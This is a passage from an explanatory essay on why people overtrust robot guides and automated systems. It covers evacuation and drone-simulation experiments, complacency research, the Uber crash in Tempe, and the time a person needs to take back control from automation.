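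When only the bonus was at stake, the failure reduced people's trust in the robot more than their use of it. Forty-two of the 60 used the robot again, though only 24 said they trusted it. Some used it again out of curiosity, some expected it to do better the second time, and others thought its help was better than none.

The participants in the maze were alone with the robot, but in a real building other people are leaving too. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner tested what people do when the robot goes one way and a crowd goes the other. They recruited 480 people online and assigned about 60 to each of eight conditions. A robot first guided each participant through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout figure-of-eight route. Then an emergency began, with a 40-second countdown.

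For half the participants, the robot then led the way to an exit on the right. For the other half, robots stood at junctions along the same route, each pointing the way to the next. In the crowd conditions, animated figures ran to the left. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away. The table shows the percentage of participants who went where the robot directed them.

| | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
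|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Robot leads after an earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Robots point, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Robots point after an earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

Without a crowd, an earlier mistake by the robot reduced the share of people who followed it from 75 to 60 per cent, a difference that could be chance in groups of this size. With a crowd, the same mistake reduced the share from 45 to 12 per cent, a drop too large to put down to chance. People may stay with a guide they doubt until they see an alternative. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations can partly offset the influence of a crowd.

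This may help explain the Georgia Tech result. The participants saw no crowd, and according to Wagner's slides, few noticed the exit sign. They could have left through the door they came in by, but it was on the same side as the smoke, and the lit-up robot was the most conspicuous thing in the hallway.

It doesn't explain everything, though. The Georgia Tech robot only pointed, and every participant in the main study followed it, whereas pointing robots in the virtual office persuaded about a quarter of people at most. Some online participants may not have understood the gesture, or may not have seen where it led before the 40 seconds ran out. A physical robot may also be harder to ignore.

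Overtrust therefore varies with the situation rather than being a fixed human tendency. Nearly everyone or nearly no one can follow the same kind of robot, depending on whether it leads or points, what it did earlier and what other people are doing. A low figure can also be bad, because if the crowd is running towards a blocked exit, only the 2 per cent who follow the robot get out.

### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

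Evacuation experiments show where people go but not how they weigh a robot's judgement against their own. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues studied this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), using a simulated drone strike in which participants made a decision before and after hearing from a robot.

Each participant played 12 rounds. In each round, eight greyscale images appeared for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. The robot then gave its own answer, which agreed with the participant's in half the rounds, at random. Finally, the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

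The researchers reminded participants that errors could kill children, but did not tell them during the task whether their answers were right. When the robot introduced itself, it said that it could make mistakes and that the decision was up to the participants. Nobody told them that its advice was random.

In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. It made no difference whether the robot was a life-sized machine in the room or a projection on a screen.

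Participants would have done better to ignore the robot, but they did not defer to it blindly. Suppose they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, in 58.3 per cent of cases each. They would have kept 41.7 per cent of their right answers and corrected 58.3 per cent of their wrong ones:

0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 ≈ 0.46

Their accuracy would then have been about 46 per cent, well below the 53.8 per cent they achieved. The reported figures imply that they reversed about 53 per cent of their right answers and about 72 per cent of their wrong ones. This assumes their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot later disagreed, which is reasonable because the disagreement was random.

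Other results suggest participants used their own judgement. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 beforehand, compared with 49 for those who changed it. People were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

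The second experiment moved online, with 423 participants and three virtual robots. One looked and behaved like a human, another was a plain machine that talked in the same way, and the third was a plain machine that answered in text. Participants reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The two robots that talked changed people's minds slightly more often (68 to 69 per cent of cases) than the one that used text (65 per cent).

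The argument about blind deference doesn't apply to the second experiment. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have been about 45 per cent, which is higher than the reported 41.3. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but the paper's regression analysis found the opposite. The experiment therefore confirms that random advice strongly influenced people, but leaves it unclear how selective they were in taking it.

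### Why people follow

Georgia Tech's researchers suspect that their robot became an "authority figure", which people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. Its label, lights and signalling arms made it look official. But an official appearance is evidently not enough, because almost half the users of the robot in the imagined maze emergency abandoned it after one failure, even though it also had arms and an emergency sign.

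Time pressure isn't a good general explanation either. In the virtual evacuations, participants faced a countdown of 40 or 60 seconds, and many still refused to follow the robot. In the drone simulation, participants could think about the image for as long as they liked, yet they reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Time pressure may still strengthen the effect of a robot's advice.

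*The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) suggests that people may follow a robot in a dangerous situation partly to shift some of the blame onto it if things go badly. It also suggests that real danger increases overtrust, which would explain why people followed a faulty robot in a smoky building but not on a screen. The maze experiments are evidence against this second idea. Fewer people chose the robot when they imagined their survival was at stake than when they stood to lose a dollar, although the two versions also differed in the robot's appearance and the instructions. The Georgia Tech participants also gave their emergency low scores for realism, so fear probably wasn't the main reason they followed the robot.

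The idea of shifted responsibility is harder to assess. It is plausible for the drone strikes, where a participant who fires on the robot's advice can blame the robot. Researchers could test it directly by asking participants who was at fault after a bad outcome and checking whether those who blamed the robot had also been quicker to follow it.

Ullrich and colleagues' experiment points to a more ordinary cause, the robot's good record. They asked 110 people to imagine going on safari for four weeks and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. As the robot kept working, people's trust rose quickly and they checked on it less. But a good record cannot explain all of the Georgia Tech results, because the participants who had just watched the robot go wrong also followed it.

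Belief in the robot's intelligence is the explanation for people giving way that has the best statistical support. Holbrook and colleagues reasoned that if people gave way only out of deference to authority, their opinion of the robot's abilities should make little difference. But in both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers when it disagreed. In the second, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.8 versus 2.9 out of 5).

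These results don't rule out deference to authority. Participants rated the robot after the task, so some may have called it intelligent to justify having given way to it. People also often defer to an authority because they think it knows more than they do, so the two explanations can overlap. Holbrook and colleagues allow for this by concluding that trust in the robot's competence motivated participants instead of, or in addition to, other motives.

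Many participants may also have trusted the experimenters. A volunteer who suspects the smoke is artificial risks little by following the robot, and may think that following it is the task, since the researchers said they were testing its ability to guide people. One participant in the Bristol gas search trusted the robots because of the university behind them. If so, the Georgia Tech participants were right to feel safe, and their behaviour is weak evidence of how people would act in a real fire.

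Evidence from people who didn't know they were in an experiment suggests that this is only part of the answer. In a 2017 study summarised in Wagner's slides, Booth and colleagues had a robot ask students to let it through a secure door. The students had recently received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse, 80 per cent opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. They were not obeying an experimenter, though they may have assumed that a robot on campus belonged to the university.

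Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, describe a virtual-reality experiment designed to address this problem. Before any emergency, the robot tells participants that they can go anywhere, leave it behind and use any exit they see, and they practise doing so. It then makes two obvious navigation errors. When a gunman attacks, the robot recommends a series of hiding places and finally tries to lead the participant towards a distant exit near the shooter, away from closer exits that other people are using to escape. In a comparison group, the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, which shows what people do without its advice.

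This design makes it very unlikely that anyone who followed the robot did so because they thought the simulation required it. Participants would still know that the bullets weren't real, so the team was adding a suit that uses electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries hurt.

A simpler possibility is that people follow a robot because they are looking at it. According to Wagner's slides, the Georgia Tech participants focused on the robot and few noticed the exit sign. If so, most never weighed the robot's directions against the sign's. A running crowd is much harder to overlook, which fits the finding that far fewer people followed the robot when a crowd appeared.

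### When following is reasonable

Following a robot is reasonable if, given what the person knows, its route is more likely to be safe than the best alternative, even if the robot turns out to be wrong.

By this standard, many people in the main Georgia Tech study made a defensible choice. Smoke filled the hallway they had come through, and a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" was pointing somewhere else. Its trouble finding a conference room was a reason to doubt its navigation, but a person could reasonably assume that the building's managers had programmed the emergency exits more carefully than the meeting rooms, or that the robot had information about the fire.

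Following the robot is harder to defend if an experimenter has just announced that it is broken. Following it toward the dark room is hardest to defend, because participants knew another way out and could see furniture in the way, which was better evidence than the robot's label.

The instructions for the imagined maze emergency stated that about half of people survived without a robot. Suppose a participant starts undecided, with a = b = 1 in the Beta model from the previous section, and gives successes and failures equal weight. After one failure, she would estimate the robot's chance of success at one in three, so she would do better alone. By this estimate, the 31 people who chose the robot again after it failed made a poor choice, unless they had reason to expect an improvement. After one success, the estimate rises to two in three, so the 29 out of 30 people who stayed with the robot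 were right.

The drone simulation is less clear-cut. Twelve rounds gave people little evidence that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have concluded this from how often it disagreed with them. If a participant is right 72 per cent of the time and a robot is equally accurate but errs independently, both will be right in 52 per cent of rounds and both wrong in 8 per cent, so they will agree in about seven rounds out of 12. The random robot agreed in about six, a difference nobody could reliably notice. Even a perfect robot would have agreed with the participant in only about nine.

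A participant who believed the robot was better at the task had good reason to accept its answer when the two disagreed. The mistake was the belief, which rested on little more than the robot's introduction and manner. This is still overtrust, but thinking harder about each image would not correct it. Participants would need to know how often the robot had been right before.

Some researchers think robots shouldn't guide people at all because of the risk of overtrust. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites this risk, along with legal and ethical concerns, and argues for robots that keep out of the way of people who are escaping. This would prevent a faulty robot from leading anyone into danger, but it would also give up the help of a working one. Evacuations without robots can be deadly too. In 2003, 100 people died in the Station nightclub fire, which Wagner's slides give as an example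 of deaths at crowded exits. During the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, loudspeaker announcements told people to return to their desks.

In the invented case, the cleaner can smell gas near the front door when the robot sends her to the rear exit. She has good reason to go, even though she knows nothing about the robot's record. If the smell gets stronger on the way, or she finds the corridor blocked, she has better evidence than the robot's directions and should turn back. But she cannot see that the supervisor's tablet has frozen, and she may follow the robot because she believes a firefighter is checking every instruction.

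## What happens to a person who supervises a robot that seldom fails?

Even with a working radio, the cleaner at the printing works may be wrong to assume that a firefighter is checking every instruction. A supervisor who has seen a robot work well for months may watch it less closely. When it fails, she may notice late, misjudge the situation or handle the joystick badly. Most research on this problem concerns autopilots and factory automation, as Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues point out in *Overtrusting robots*, so applying it to search robots takes some guesswork.

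### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem, mainly in industrial process plants. Designers may automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever tasks they don't know how to automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. These takeovers are rare and difficult, and automation has removed the routine work that would have prepared the operators for them. Bainbridge argues that operators need more skill than average and a lighter workload when they take over, because something is probably already wrong with the plant.

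Suppose the robot in our example drives itself across clear floors and hands control to its supervisor only when it gets wedged under a fallen shelf. Her first manoeuvre of the evening is then the hardest one in the building. If she had steered the robot through every room, she would have practised on dozens of doorways first.

Bainbridge also doubts that a person can check a machine that makes better or faster decisions than people do. The operator cannot follow each calculation as it happens, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. At the printing works, the supervisor can see that the robot has turned left, but she cannot review all the sensor measurements that led to the turn.

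### Vigilance and complacency

Citing research from 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

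Complacency means checking a machine too little because one assumes it is working. A complacent supervisor may be wide awake and busy with something else. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish complacency from overtrust, which they see as more active because the person credits the machine with abilities it lacks.

The best-known experiments on complacency are in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes in detail what appears to be the main experiment.

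In that experiment, 24 adults steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The software corrected those it detected, and participants had ten seconds to spot and correct each one it missed.

| Group | Malfunctions the software caught in ten minutes | Malfunctions left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 | 2 |
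| Constant, low reliability | 9 | 7 |
| Varying reliability | 9 and 14 in turn | 7 and 2 in turn |

In the first ten minutes, the people with constant and varying software did about equally well. After that, those with varying software caught significantly more of the malfunctions left to them. Their detection rate rose above 80 per cent after the fourth ten-minute block, while the rate for people with constant software stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the team switched the automation off. The people who had used constant software improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the others, although everyone now had the same task.

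People whose constant software caught nine of 16 malfunctions were about as inattentive as people whose software caught 14, and the difference was not significant. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed opinion early on of a machine that always performs the same way, and then stop questioning it.

This result complicates the common view that people watch a machine less closely the more reliable it is, but doesn't refute it. Each constant condition had only six people, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and both versions of the software failed far more often than a good robot would. The team thought complacency could limit performance even when automation is 99 to 100 per cent reliable, but did not test this.

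Parasuraman and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when people had only the gauges to monitor. These participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. People in the main experiment may therefore have neglected the gauges partly because they chose to focus on their other tasks. They were told to concentrate on steering and fuel, although they were also told that the software was imperfect and needed supervision. This could explain why they missed malfunctions, but not why those whose software had constant reliability missed more, since everyone received the same instructions.

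A fire service might conclude that the supervisor shouldn't also have to brief crews and answer the radio. That seems sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence that she would then stay attentive on a long, quiet shift. Its sessions lasted only half an hour, and the software missed something every few minutes.

### Automation bias and situation awareness

A supervisor can also see a warning sign and dismiss it because of automation bias. In the flight simulator, a green light marked "OK" stayed on whenever the software missed a malfunction, so anyone who saw the off-centre needle below it had conflicting evidence. The team recorded whether and how fast people responded, but these measurements can't distinguish people who failed to look at the needle from those who saw it and believed the light.

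The drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues is clearer evidence of deference, because participants considered one image at a time and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. But they had no prior record of the robot being reliable, so the simulation does not show that long experience with a successful robot causes the bias.

Inattention and automation bias need different remedies. A reminder to check the tablet may help a supervisor who has looked away. If she is already looking but believes a faulty gas reading, she needs independent evidence, such as a second sensor.

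A supervisor who recognises a fault may still not know enough about the situation to deal with it. Bainbridge observes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine immediately must act on minimal information.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this using a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a decision. When the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving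 it.

If they are right, telling the supervisor to watch more closely may not help much. When she chooses which door the robot should take, she has to think about where each corridor leads, but when the robot chooses, she can follow the same picture without forming a mental map of the building. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) considers the idea that people would stay more involved if they shared a task with the machine, instead of one of them doing it all.

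Automation can also hide a fault from an attentive supervisor. Bainbridge warns that an automatic controller may compensate for a growing problem until the problem is beyond control. If one of the robot's wheels starts to drag, for example, the software may steer against it and keep a straight course. The supervisor then sees nothing unusual until the wheel locks. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

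### Loss of skill

Physical skills deteriorate without practice, particularly the sense of when to act and how strongly. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. After a long time only monitoring, a former expert may overshoot too. He may then be unable to tell whether a fault or his own clumsy control is making the plant respond badly.

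Knowledge also fades when people seldom use it, and Bainbridge thinks they need practice and feedback to acquire it. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. A fire service could face the same problem when the firefighters who learned to drive robots by hand retire.

Bainbridge's argument is plausible, but she doesn't measure the loss of skill. The studies she cites on manual control compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones rather than following the same people through years of monitoring. Her paper therefore doesn't show how quickly a robot operator's skills would fade.

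Supervising software for a short time may not make people worse at taking over. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people perform three simulated flight tasks by hand for ten minutes. Software then did one of the tasks for ten minutes before people took it back. After four rounds, the team found no lasting drop in performance when people returned to manual control. People also did better at some of their remaining tasks while the software was working. However, ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade.

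The same people were poor supervisors. The team programmed the software to make occasional small errors, such as letting a target drift, and participants reported only 25 to 50 per cent of them, depending on the task. Participants may have noticed other errors and forgotten them, because the team did not ask for reports after every block. It didn't want people to concentrate on looking for errors.

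Bainbridge suggests keeping operators' skills fresh by letting them control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. She thinks it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She calls it a "final irony" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

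Training can cause problems of its own. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem worse. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend this idea to the training and procedures that engineers use to help operators. Bainbridge had already pointed out that companies train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover what has happened.

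### When a more reliable robot is safer

If people miss a larger share of a robot's failures as it improves, the improvement could in principle make the work more dangerous. Whether it does depends on how much the robot improves and how much worse its supervisor gets at noticing failures.

In an invented example, a robot makes 200 moves in a shift. An early version fails once in 50 moves, and its supervisor misses 10 per cent of the failures. A much more reliable version fails once in 1,000 moves, but its supervisor misses half of the failures. The table also includes a version only slightly more reliable than the first.

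| Robot fails once in | Failures per shift | Share the supervisor misses | Uncaught failures per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 moves | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 100 moves | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| 1,000 moves | 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 |

The best version of the robot fails one-twentieth as often as the first, but uncaught failures fall only to a quarter. It is still safer, though by less than its reliability suggests. With the slightly better version, more failures go uncaught than with the first, because the supervisor's lapses outweigh the improvement in reliability.

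A more reliable robot leaves more failures uncaught only if the share its supervisor misses grows by a larger factor than the number of failures shrinks. If she misses 10 per cent at first, that share can grow at most tenfold, to all of them. A robot that fails less than a tenth as often as before therefore leaves fewer failures uncaught, even if nobody watches it. Uncaught failures can increase when a modest improvement in reliability changes people's behaviour a lot.

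This calculation treats all failures as equally harmful, which favours the best robot. Engineers tend to fix common and well-understood faults first, so the failures that remain may be the strangest and most dangerous. If each uncaught failure of the best robot did more than four times as much harm as one of the first robot's, the first robot would be safer overall. The best robot's supervisor also sees a failure only once in five shifts on average, so she gets little practice handling them.

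### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, and an employee, called the operator, sat at the wheel to supervise the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

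The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
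| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

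Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies during that second, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, even the hardest braking Uber allowed the software to use could not have prevented the collision. In such cases, the software was designed to slow the car only gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

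The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only afterwards. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet, but its records showed no such activity. The board concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

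About 19 minutes earlier, the software had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator had taken control three seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to an alert 5.6 seconds before impact, she would have had 2.6 seconds left, and the board calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. But the software had no basis for an alert that early, because it was not yet predicting a collision.

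#### The missing safeguards

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

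Uber also had Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may overstate the benefit. In the simulations, Volvo's system also warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. In this respect, the Uber operator had less help than the driver of an ordinary Volvo of the same model.

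A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. In occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had found 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others.

#### What the board blamed

The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving software because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board does not assign legal liability.

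According to the board, the operator's long distraction was a typical effect of complacency about automation. That is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. But boredom on that drive can't fully explain it, because she began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The board also describes one of her long glances, earlier in the trip on the same stretch of road, as deliberate distraction. We can't tell from the crash alone whether she would have watched the road if the car had made more mistakes.

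The laboratory finding that people monitor well when they have no other task offers limited reassurance here, because the operator had few duties besides monitoring and still found something else to do. A fire service that frees its supervisor from other work would still need to know whether she is watching.

It is hard to put most of the blame on the operator. According to the board's own account of the research, people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, yet Uber relied on one person to do it. She chose to watch television. But Uber could foresee that some operators would stop paying attention, and it had removed the colleague and the emergency braking that might have made up for their inattention.

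#### Supervised weapons

Soldiers were supervising the American Patriot missile batteries that mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A crew may have only seconds to decide whether the system has identified an aircraft correctly, so even an attentive crew could have no time to find evidence against what the screen shows. The two losses are therefore less direct evidence of complacency than the Tempe crash.

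## Can a person take control back in time?

A supervisor can rescue a robot only if she is quicker than the danger. She has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it. The link adds a delay in both directions, because the picture on her tablet is already slightly old and her command takes time to arrive. A takeover works only if

time to notice + understand + decide and act + signal delay both ways < time to harm

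Suppose the invented robot in the printing works is driving at 1 metre per second towards an open shaft 6 metres ahead, so it will reach the shaft in 6 seconds. The supervisor needs 2 seconds to notice, 3 to understand and 1 to decide and act, and the link adds 1 second in total. That makes 7 seconds, so the robot falls a second before her command reaches it. At half the speed, the robot would take 12 seconds to reach the shaft, and her command would arrive in time.

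| | Time needed | Time to the shaft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 7 s | 6 s | Too late |
| 0.5 m/s | 7 s | 12 s | Stops 2.5 m short |
| 1 m/s, but she presses stop before she understands | 4 s | 6 s | Stops 2 m short |

Pressing stop before working out the problem saves 3 seconds. This wastes some time if nothing was wrong, and it doesn't help if the robot is somewhere it shouldn't stay, such as a doorway people need to escape through.

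These figures are for a robot that stops instantly and a supervisor who is looking at the tablet. A heavy robot needs room to brake, so she has to act while it can still stop in time. Attention also tends to drift when a robot is reliable. If hers has drifted and she takes 8 seconds to notice, she will be too late even at the lower speed.

### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from people in cars that drive themselves part of the time. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The highest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

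To find out what makes people slower, the team compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Slower condition | Compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only visible | Alert by sound or vibration | 1.4 s* |
| More time available | Less time available | 1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | Not using one | 1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | 1.2 s* |
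| First takeover | Second takeover | 1.0 s |
| Other traffic | No traffic | 0.5 s* |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers seem to take longer to take back control when they have time to spare, because they first check the mirrors or adjust their position. A long takeover time therefore does not always mean poor performance. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, perhaps for the same reason.

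The difference between a first and a second takeover matters most for a fire service. A supervisor whose robot rarely fails will face most failures without recent practice, so results from participants who have just rehearsed will overstate how quickly she can take over.

The average is also a poor guide to how much time a design should allow. Some drivers take much longer than average to take over, and accidents happen in these slow cases. EE World reports that Eriksson and Stanton found a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing urgent was happening. Zhang and colleagues say that studies leave out drivers who never responded, which makes the averages too low. They warn against using their results to set a safe time limit.

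Car designers call the time between the alert and the danger the time budget. Researchers often test a budget of 7 seconds, but *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, found that studies recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budgets left an average of 6 seconds after that, which drivers need to steer or brake safely. A simulator experiment, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), found that 7 seconds often failed to meet drivers' needs, especially in complex situations.

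With a very long time budget, the alert may come well before any visible danger, and the driver may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend that the car predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a buffer. That seems sensible, but the car can only warn early about dangers it detects early.

### Touching the controls without understanding the scene

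Many studies stop timing the takeover when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. A driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane.

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured several stages of the takeover separately. They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator. Some drove by hand, some monitored the automation, and others read articles or played Tetris on a tablet until they got an alert to take over. The table shows how long it took for 90 per cent of the highly distracted drivers to reach each stage.

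| Stage | Time after the alert |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 s |
| First looked at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Most of the drivers who took over from the automated system had control of the car for several seconds before they checked their speed or the traffic behind them. They looked at the mirror and speedometer up to 5 seconds later than people who had been driving by hand.

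A glance is only indirect evidence of understanding, since a driver can look in a mirror without taking anything in. The drivers also knew the automation would stay on until they switched it off, so they may have hurried less than they would in an emergency.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated motorway scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, with four or six other cars. After each scene, participants placed the cars on a map and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. Participants placed the cars more accurately the longer they watched, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, after which accuracy levelled off. Their judgement of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

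A real driver would need more time than the participants, who did not have to put down a phone or reach for a steering wheel first. But a driver can avoid a collision without remembering every car. Lu and colleagues cite a simulator study in which people needed at least 8 seconds' warning to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as if they had been driving all along. Other simulator work suggests that drivers may need 20 to 40 seconds to control the car as steadily as before.

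If the supervisor at the printing works needs 7 seconds to understand the scene instead of 3, the whole takeover takes 11 seconds. She has 12 seconds when the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, so she barely makes it. If she needs 12 seconds to understand the scene, the takeover takes 16 seconds and she is too late.

Hurrying the supervisor may not make a takeover safer. Zhang and colleagues point out that in several studies, drivers who had little time reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard. A supervisor who grabs the joystick after 2 seconds might steer the robot away from the shaft and into a gas cylinder beside it.

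### From the driver's seat to a tablet

Measurements from cars don't transfer exactly even to other cars. Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The people in these cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly a distracted person would take over. The Uber operator in Tempe, who was also paid to watch, took 3 seconds to respond to an alert 19 minutes before the crash.

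A remote supervisor cannot feel the robot tilt or hear its wheels slip, and sees only what the camera shows. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, considers it inevitable that a remote operator knows less about the situation than someone inside the vehicle. More pictures don't always help. In one of her experiments, people understood a driving scene worse when they also had a rear-view picture. In another, people reacted faster and more accurately to 360-degree video in a headset than on a screen.

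In other respects, it is easier to take control of a search robot than of a car. The robot moves at walking pace and can usually stop where it is, whereas a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. The figures for cars therefore probably overstate how hard it is for a supervisor to stop a robot, and understate how hard it is to steer one out of an unfamiliar room.

The communications link may be a small part of the delay. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the US, has staff who advise its cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for those abroad, or about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for a round trip. A person takes far longer to react. But a median doesn't show the longest delays, and a fire crew's radio signal has to get through walls. The Office of Senator Markey, which questioned seven operators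 of automated vehicles in 2026, found that delays varied between companies and that each seemed to decide for itself how much delay was safe.

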